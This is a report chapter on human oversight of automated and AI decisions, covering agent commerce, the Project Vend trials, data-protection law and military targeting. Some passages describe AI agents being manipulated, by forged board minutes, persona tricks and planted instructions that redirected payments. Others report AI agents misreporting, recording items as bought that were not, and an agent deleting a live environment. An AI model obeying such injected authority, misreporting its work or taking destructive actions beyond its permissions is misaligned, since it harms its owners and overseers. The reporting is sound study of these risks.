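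Suppose a product manager wants a sign-in service and is present to approve the purchase. The agent finds a service, and the merchant prepares a cart with the exact product and price and signs it, committing to those terms. The manager examines the cart on a trusted screen and signs it too, typically by unlocking a key stored on their device. This is full human review, because the agent cannot change the product or the price afterwards without invalidating the signatures.

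If the manager will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance. In the first version of AP2, the agent describes the request in ordinary language, such as "a sign-in service for up to $50 a month", and the manager confirms the description. The mandate must have an expiry date, and it can also list permitted merchants and products or require that the purchase be refundable. By default, the manager must also confirm the final cart. If they turn this setting off and sign the mandate, the agent can choose the service, the merchant, the price and when to buy, within the mandate's conditions.

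The merchant can check that the signature was made with the customer's key, that the mandate has not expired, and that the sale meets the mandate's conditions. If unsure, the merchant can ask the customer to come back and confirm. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

None of them can verify that the manager understood the description. The agent wrote it, and a manager who confirms it in a hurry may not notice that a condition is missing, such as a requirement that customer data stay in Europe. The mandate would then be valid evidence that the manager consented to the wrong purchase. Each merchant sees only its own sale, so the payment provider or the customer has to enforce any limit on total spending.

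Amazon's agents use a simpler open protocol called x402. A website responds to the agent's request with a price, and the agent's digital wallet returns a signed payment. The signature proves that the wallet authorised the payment, but the basic exchange contains no record of what the customer asked the agent to buy. A company that wants to reconstruct the request later has to keep its own records of the instructions, budget and buying policy that applied at the time.

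### Tests with real and simulated money

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted about a month. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

The second phase of the experiment went better, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius received newer models and better tools, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before answering customers. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Claudius had no access to a payment interface and always had to check with a person before buying stock, so the improved results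 came from a shop where purchases still involved human review.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many weaknesses. A company that uses one agent to approve another's purchases gets less protection than a second approval would normally provide.

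The Wall Street Journal tested both versions in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025, as its columnist Joanna Stern described in an article republished by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists could message Claudius. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free. Another got it to stop charging by accusing it of breaking a company rule that he had made up. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, then gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

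With the newer model and Seymour in charge, the agents resisted the journalists for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour's power to approve anything. Claudius passed them on, Seymour accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions as the conversations grew longer. The model also had fewer safeguards than the version Anthropic's customers use. Still, the journalists needed only a document that appeared to carry more authority than the agents had, and did not have to break into any system.

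By mid-2026, a newer agent had resisted a similar trick. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One journalist sent it a forged letter that used the hotel's letterhead and named senior staff, but Vendo refused the request. This was a single attempt, less persistent than the Journal's, so it does not show that forgery no longer works.

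When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. A manager who relied on Vendo's own notes would have seen nothing wrong until it was almost too late. The supplier's confirmations would have been a better record to check.

Andon has since given agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco to test an AI system responsible for the whole operation, as Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reported. The agent hired two full-time workers. Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says that its businesses have no human decision-makers, as Lichtenberg reports. But Andon formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so people at the company did limit the risks the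 agent could impose on its staff.

While these experiments tested whether people could cheat an agent, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether agents get their owners good prices. Each of 69 employees received a $100 budget and told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the run whose deals were carried out, they agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. When the employees exchanged the goods, one received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

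Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

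The participants did not notice the difference between the two models, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference either.

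A manager who approves orders one at a time could find each one reasonable and still miss that the agent is overpaying. A buyer that pays $2.45 too much on a $20 item loses about 12 per cent. On $1 million of orders, the same proportion would be about $120,000, although prices among colleagues in an office may be a poor guide to prices between companies. To discover the loss, the company would have to compare its prices with those another agent or a human buyer obtained for the same goods.

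Microsoft researchers used synthetic data to simulate a larger market, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers only when the search gave them an ideal set of options, and their performance fell sharply as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

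The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Planted instructions redirected all payments from agents that used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may resist manipulation much better. The preference for first offers could be harder to notice, because the customer receives a real product from a real seller. If it persists in real markets, sellers will compete to answer first, and buyers will lose some of the benefit of competition because of the speed that Yanchyshyn values.

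### Government buying and Albania's "minister"

Public bodies have another reason to automate purchases, because officials can take bribes. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement. He promised it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant that helped citizens obtain official documents through the government's online portal.

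Diella received less authority than the title suggests. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting the system up and running it. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move out of the ministries step by step, so he was announcing a plan rather than an existing power to award contracts. Under Albania's procurement law, the public body making the purchase awards the contract. Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight Diella would have, or how the government would prevent people from manipulating the system.

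Software could make some kinds of corruption harder, because bidders cannot bribe a system that applies the same published criteria to every bid. But whoever writes the criteria can decide the tender before any bids arrive by including a requirement that only one company can meet. Whoever configures the system or controls its data can also favour a bidder. Albania would need to publish the criteria, record changes to the system and let losing bidders appeal to a person. Otherwise, the opportunity for corruption may move from the officials who evaluate bids to those who prepare the evaluation.

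US federal procurement rules are stricter and allow only contracting officers, who hold a written grant of authority, to sign contracts for the government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its representative lacks authority. A supplier that makes a deal with a federal agency's AI system therefore has good reason to insist on a contracting officer's approval. The risk is lower with a private company's agent, because courts are more likely to hold the company to the deal.

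### Who has to honour a bad contract

US law already addresses whether software agents can form a contract, so Anthropic's statement after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is too strong, at least on that question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines "electronic agents" broadly enough to include programs that act without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

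The law treats an electronic agent as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense, which an employee or a broker can be. It generally attributes the tool's actions to whoever uses it. A company therefore cannot escape a contract merely by showing that nobody reviewed it. Whether the company can recover its loss from the supplier of the AI system depends largely on its contract with that supplier.

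Courts held companies responsible for what their computers did long before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court ruled that an insurer was bound by its computer's mistaken reinstatement of a lapsed policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The case concerned misleading information, not a contract made by the chatbot, but it shows that a company can expect little sympathy if it blames its own software.

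A buyer has a better chance of cancelling a contract if the seller deceived its agent. Under ordinary US contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract it entered because of the other side's fraud. A customer who obtained free goods with forged board minutes, as the Journal's reporter did in the test, would have a weak claim to keep them. The same reasoning should apply to a seller that hides instructions in its offer to make an agent pay more, though the buyer would have to find the instructions and prove their effect.

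Some contracts are unenforceable whatever the parties intended. In Project Vend, Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law prohibits onion futures. If they had gone ahead, neither side could have counted on a court to enforce the deal, and the shop might still have broken the law.

The law on mistakes is harder to apply to AI agents. US courts may let a party out of a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic fact, did not accept the risk of that mistake, and the other side knew or had reason to know of it. But a program does not "know" anything in the ordinary legal sense. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he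 wrote the program that profited. It found that he had not designed it to exploit others' mistakes, and held the platform liable for breaching its contract by reversing the trades.

That test suits software with fixed rules, because its programmer can foresee roughly what it will do. It is less suitable for a language model that works out its own strategy, because the model may act in a situation nobody considered beforehand. The 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade-law commission, takes a different approach. Under an optional provision, one party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known this. The provision applies only in countries that adopt it.

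Most bad purchases fall under none of these exceptions. The people whose Haiku agents overpaid could not complain of fraud, illegality or an obvious mistake, because their agents had only made worse bargains than a better agent would have. US electronic-transactions law also has a rule for errors, but it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and has no chance to correct it, not a company whose own agent made the mistake.

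The outcome is less certain when an agent exceeds its owner's instructions. Suppose the product manager sets a limit of $50 a month and the agent agrees to pay $400. If the seller never saw the limit and $400 is a normal price, a court may well hold the company to the contract, just as it might if an employee with apparent authority had ignored a private instruction. If the seller received a signed mandate with the $50 limit, it should have known that the company had not agreed to $400. A company therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to show sellers what its agent may do, although it may prefer to withhold its maximum price during negotiation.

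## Laws and company rules that required a human decision

Contract law generally holds a company to the agreements its software makes, even if no person reviewed the terms. Data-protection law deals with the people affected by automated decisions, who may lose a loan or a job because of a calculation that nobody checked. Since 2018, the EU has given these people a right to a human decision in some cases. The UK has narrowed its version of this right, and the EU has postponed separate rules on human oversight. Several US states, by contrast, now require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care.

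### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

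Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee glances at the computer's recommendation and clicks "refuse", the lender can argue that a person decided and the article does not apply. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), notes that human review has two functions in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is also a duty for organisations. The first function gives an organisation a reason to appoint a reviewer even if that reviewer never changes a decision.

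The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 on *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a consumer because of his SCHUFA score. He asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score and to erase the data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. As the National Law Review describes it, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because any harm to the consumer came from the lender's independent choice.

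The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused credit in almost every case where the score was too low. A ruling the other way would have left a gap in the law. The lender would have been responsible for the decision but unable to explain the score, and the rules on automated decisions would not have required the agency, which could explain it, to do so.

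The ruling did not prohibit credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in German law permitted the scoring.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how strongly a lender draws on the score. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores seems to fall under it. One that refuses 60, because its staff also look at rent, savings and recent changes of job, probably does not. A court would consider not only how often decisions matched the score, but also what the staff looked at and what happened when one of them wanted to depart from it.

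### One loan refusal under the old and new UK rules

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They cover decisions such as a program refusing someone's online application for a £5,000 loan within seconds.

| | Refused before 5 February 2026 | Refused since then |
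|---|---|---|
| **May software decide alone?** | Only if necessary for the contract, authorised by law, or with explicit consent | Yes, on nearly any legal basis for using the data |
| **What if it uses health data?** | Only with explicit consent, or for a substantial public interest set out in law | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus a contractual need or legal authority |
| **What can the applicant ask for?** | Human intervention, a chance to give a view, and a way to contest the refusal | The same, plus information about the decision |

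The applicant may notice no difference, because under the old rule a lender could often argue that an instant decision was necessary for the contract, or ask for consent on the application form. The change matters more where those exceptions were hard to use. For example, an employer sorting thousands of job applications could not easily rely on consent, because applicants may not feel free to refuse it. The new rules are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out, so someone refused on 4 February keeps whatever rights the old article gave them.

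A program can now make decisions that used to need a person, and a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant asks. A lender can use such a program to refuse 10,000 people overnight, and it needs only enough staff to review the complaints.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Court considered a similar question in the SCHUFA case, but its 2023 ruling does not bind British courts. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to specify whether the 12-second approval counts.

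The Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as is practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. If an analyst could intervene but never does, the decisions would therefore not count as entirely automated, though a loan officer who behaved the same way might well fail the Act's ordinary test.

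### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the product. Article 14 of the Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and credit assessment. An agent that writes code or buys software is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself.

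Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply with someone on the loop.

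The EU AI Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The second confirmation can therefore be missing in many of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

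Telling reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to cure it, because training and instructions have helped little in experiments. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on the suppliers of AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Suppliers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control how many cases an employer gives a reviewer or how quickly the reviewer must finish them. The Act does separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to appoint competent overseers with the necessary training and authority.

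None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and enforcing the rules without them would raise costs too much. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

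The delay will last longer for some systems than the dates suggest. If a company first sells a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling copies after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private employers have no final date. Suppliers of AI agents replace the underlying model every few months, so the length of their delay will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

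The same regulation weakened an existing duty on companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies must now "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. For regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other EU safety laws already give equivalent protection. It can then limit several of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including those on human oversight.

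Article 22 itself has not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law, also part of its "digital omnibus" of simplifications, that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would settle an old argument in favour of lenders, who would no longer have to explain why a person could not make it. Governments were unenthusiastic, and the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have gone from an early compromise text by the Council, which represents the member states.

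The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. EU leaders had asked for a deal on all such packages before the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Until both institutions adopt a text, the 2018 wording and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply. The delay to Article 14, however, is already law.

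### Meta's product risk reviews

Companies can drop their own requirements for human approval much faster. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, Meta's reviewers had to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and conditions. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the conditions. A person would review a project only if it involved new risks or the team asked for a review.

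Current and former employees objected. One former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would raise the risks because the company would be less likely to prevent problems before they reached the public. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employers do not judge them on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises.

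Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. The documents NPR had seen suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be accurate if Meta expected to find many low-risk changes within sensitive areas. In that case, the important decision is how to classify each project's risk, which depends on answers from the team that wants to launch it.

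In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. In a memo reported by Business Insider, Michel Protti, the executive responsible for privacy and compliance, told staff that moving from manual to automated reviews had made the results more accurate and reliable, and that some areas needed fewer people. Meta published no error rates for either process, so outsiders cannot check whether the results improved. The cuts also make the change harder to reverse, because a company can restore human approval the same day only if the reviewers still work there. Otherwise it has to recruit and train new ones first.

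### A sign-off removed in Utah and one restored at Amazon

In January 2026, Utah waived its usual rules so that the start-up Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's sign-off. The programme covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and left out painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could issue further renewals on its own.

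A trial period like this is better than removing review on the first day, but 250 cases reveal little about rare errors. If the true rate of dangerous renewals were 1.2 per cent, the doctors would still find none in 250 cases about one time in twenty. Even after a faultless trial, the state therefore could not confidently rule out a rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 100 dangerous renewals in the next 10,000. It would need about 3,000 faultless cases to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence. A fair comparison would also count the patients endangered by running out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

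Amazon went in the opposite direction after a failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by Amazon's cloud customers went down for 13 hours in December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in this case.

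Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings, which were broader than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is sensible whichever explanation is right, since a second reviewer protects against both an agent's bad judgment and a person's excessive permissions. The case for restoring approval was unusually simple because the outage was visible and its cause was easy to trace. A faulty risk assessment, by contrast, might do harm for years before anyone connected it with the missing reviewer.

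### US laws on insurance denials

After reports of practices such as Cigna's doctors signing denials in batches, US states began to specify who must decide when an insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only qualified professionals to judge medical necessity. Texas has barred insurers' reviewers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

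The Arizona wording addresses batch signing most directly, because it regulates how the doctor decides as well as who signs. It is still hard to enforce from outside, because a doctor who spends ten seconds on a file can claim to have used independent judgment, and the patient sees only the letter. California and Texas laws let regulators inspect the software, which helps them find out what the doctor saw before signing. Inspectors would learn more if they also had records of how long each review took and how often doctors departed from the recommendation.

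These laws let insurers approve claims automatically and require a person only for denials, so the required review covers the decisions most likely to harm the patient. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for loans or job applications. It would be less suitable for an agent that buys software or changes code, because the harm there usually comes from approving an action.

### Cost, consistency and the right to contest

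The British government considered the old rules on automated decisions too complex. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, lists speed and consistency as the main benefits of automation. Software with fixed rules treats applicants with identical records alike, while two loan officers might treat them differently. The evidence on human performance also supports relaxing the rules. If reviewers mostly follow the machine, requiring human involvement adds their wages to the cost of each decision and improves few decisions. Letting a lender automate openly and offer a proper appeal may even be more honest than making it employ people to confirm the software's refusals.

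But an appeal helps only those who make one. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and 500 of the refusals are wrong. Careful staff who review every case in advance and catch half of the errors would correct 250. Nominal review might catch 25. If there is no advance review, and one in five of the wrongly refused applicants appeals successfully, the lender corrects 100. If applicants appealed as rarely as the US insurance customers who contested two denials in every 1,000, there would be 20 appeals and at most 20 corrections.

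Whether the UK's change is an improvement depends on how good the advance reviews were and how many people now contest decisions. The Act gives applicants a right to information, which should lead to more appeals if lenders explain their reasons clearly. An applicant who is told only that "our automated system was unable to approve your application" has no explanation to dispute.

Accountability is harder to measure. A loan officer can explain a refusal to the applicant, a manager or a court, and may hesitate to sign one they could not defend. The company is still legally responsible for an automated refusal, but its staff may not consider the case until the applicant complains. Automation removes little accountability if the previous reviewer did not read the file either, but more if the reviewer knew the person's circumstances and had the power to act on them, as the call workers did at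 the child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

The right to contest a decision also works only if somebody knows about it and has a reason to object, as a refused borrower or a patient with an unpaid bill does. Nobody is told when an AI system clears a risky product for launch, or when an agent accepts poor contract terms on its owner's behalf. Waiting for complaints cannot replace reviewing such decisions beforehand, because the first complaint may come only after the harm has spread.

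## How AI entered military targeting decisions

Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so human review of a target has to come before the attack. The US and Israeli armed forces both say that people still decide whether to strike. Since the 1980s, however, software has taken over more and more of the work that leads up to this decision, and some weapons now complete an attack after losing contact with their operator.

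### What software does along the kill chain

The kill chain is the military sequence of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then assessing the result. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) describes choosing a target as narrowing a pool of candidates in several stages. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and Sari examines what this duty means when software narrows the pool.

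The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, can help at most of these stages. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, Maven's image-recognition software searches satellite pictures, video and radar data for possible targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven then combines this material with electronic communications and other sources in a single picture of the battlefield. It also works out which unit is best placed to strike a target, and suggests a direction of attack and suitable munitions.

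KTVZ, a US television station, described a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. With Maven, they can send a detection straight into a "workflow" for commanders to consider.

Suppose the software detects 10,000 vehicles and buildings in a day, marks 500 of them as probably military, and shows a commander the 50 most important. The commander refuses five. A person has approved all 45 strikes, but the software eliminated 9,950 of the 10,000 candidates. It also selected the evidence the commander saw about the remaining 50, so the commander could catch a mistake only if that evidence revealed it.

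The last step in targeting, assessing the result, gets less attention than the earlier steps. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an armed force cannot tell whether its software has made targeting better or worse.

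### Air defence and the Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, tracks and classifies objects in the air. It can then recommend firing, or fire automatically while its crew watches, as the Phalanx gun on ships can. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired. A British inquiry found that their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

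On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case they needed them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop, while the second crew were on the loop and did not realise that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

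The Patriots also engaged nine real Iraqi missiles, according to a 2005 review by a US Defense Science Board task force. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat, it would have produced about four false targets, almost half as many as the real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control over the system's major actions. More control would have helped only if operators also had the time and information to question the computer's classification, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

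### Lavender and the selection of people

A Patriot responds to an object that seems to be attacking, whereas in Gaza, software helped the army decide which people to attack, according to Israeli intelligence officers. Six officers described a system called Lavender to the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024. They said it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

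The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed wide use of the list. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. The army did not attack everyone Lavender had marked, so this is not the number of people it killed by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The check would find women whom the system had confused with male militants, but it would miss a male civilian who had the same name as a militant or a phone that a militant had once used.

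The length of the list also depended on the cut-off score the army chose. Lowering the cut-off would add people whom the system had identified with less certainty, across the whole population at once. The officer who set it therefore had more influence over who was on the list than anyone who spent 20 seconds reviewing a name.

Commanders also made decisions that Lavender did not require, and these would have led to civilian deaths even if it had identified every militant correctly. The officers said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant, and that it often attacked these men at home, with their families, because the men were easier to find there.

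The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has not published records that would settle the dispute, such as records of how long analysts spent on each name, which other sources they opened, and how many names they removed.

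### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

In Ukraine, radio jamming gave both sides a reason to automate the end of an attack. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Close to the target, jamming or the terrain often cuts the radio link, and an ordinary drone crashes or misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone follows that object on camera and steers into it without further instructions from the pilot.

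Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would need only one or two, which saves money and puts fewer pilots at risk.

With this arrangement, a person still finds, identifies and chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone back once the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a soldier surrenders or a civilian car stops beside the tank in that time, the pilot cannot stop the strike. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell after firing it either, but a drone, unlike a shell, can mistake one vehicle for another and follow it.

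A drone that searches an area and picks its own target leaves the pilot with much less control, because the pilot may never see what it attacks. Choosing targets is still difficult to automate. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The two kinds of drone may carry nearly the same camera and computer, so an army could move from one to the other with a software update.

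### Maven and language models in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over the project. The system had a much larger test in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

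The military also used language models. Anthropic's Claude helped to organise the first day's 1,000 attacks, according to NOTUS. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's main worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists, and that it could not see how the military was using it. The wider dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon centred on lethal autonomous weapons, not target lists. A model that summarises reports very well can still be unreliable at deciding which building belongs on a target list, so the military would have needed to test it on that task.

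One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent longer than that on each target. If 20 teams had shared the work, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. Planners had also prepared many targets before the war, when there was no such hurry. The number of strikes therefore suggests how much review the military needed to do, but finding out how much it did would require records of the reviews.

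The pressure to hurry may have grown after the first day. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that in any conflict the prepared target list runs low after about two weeks, and commanders start demanding new targets. Over the rest of the first month, US and Israeli forces struck about 400 targets a day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. A commander can use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

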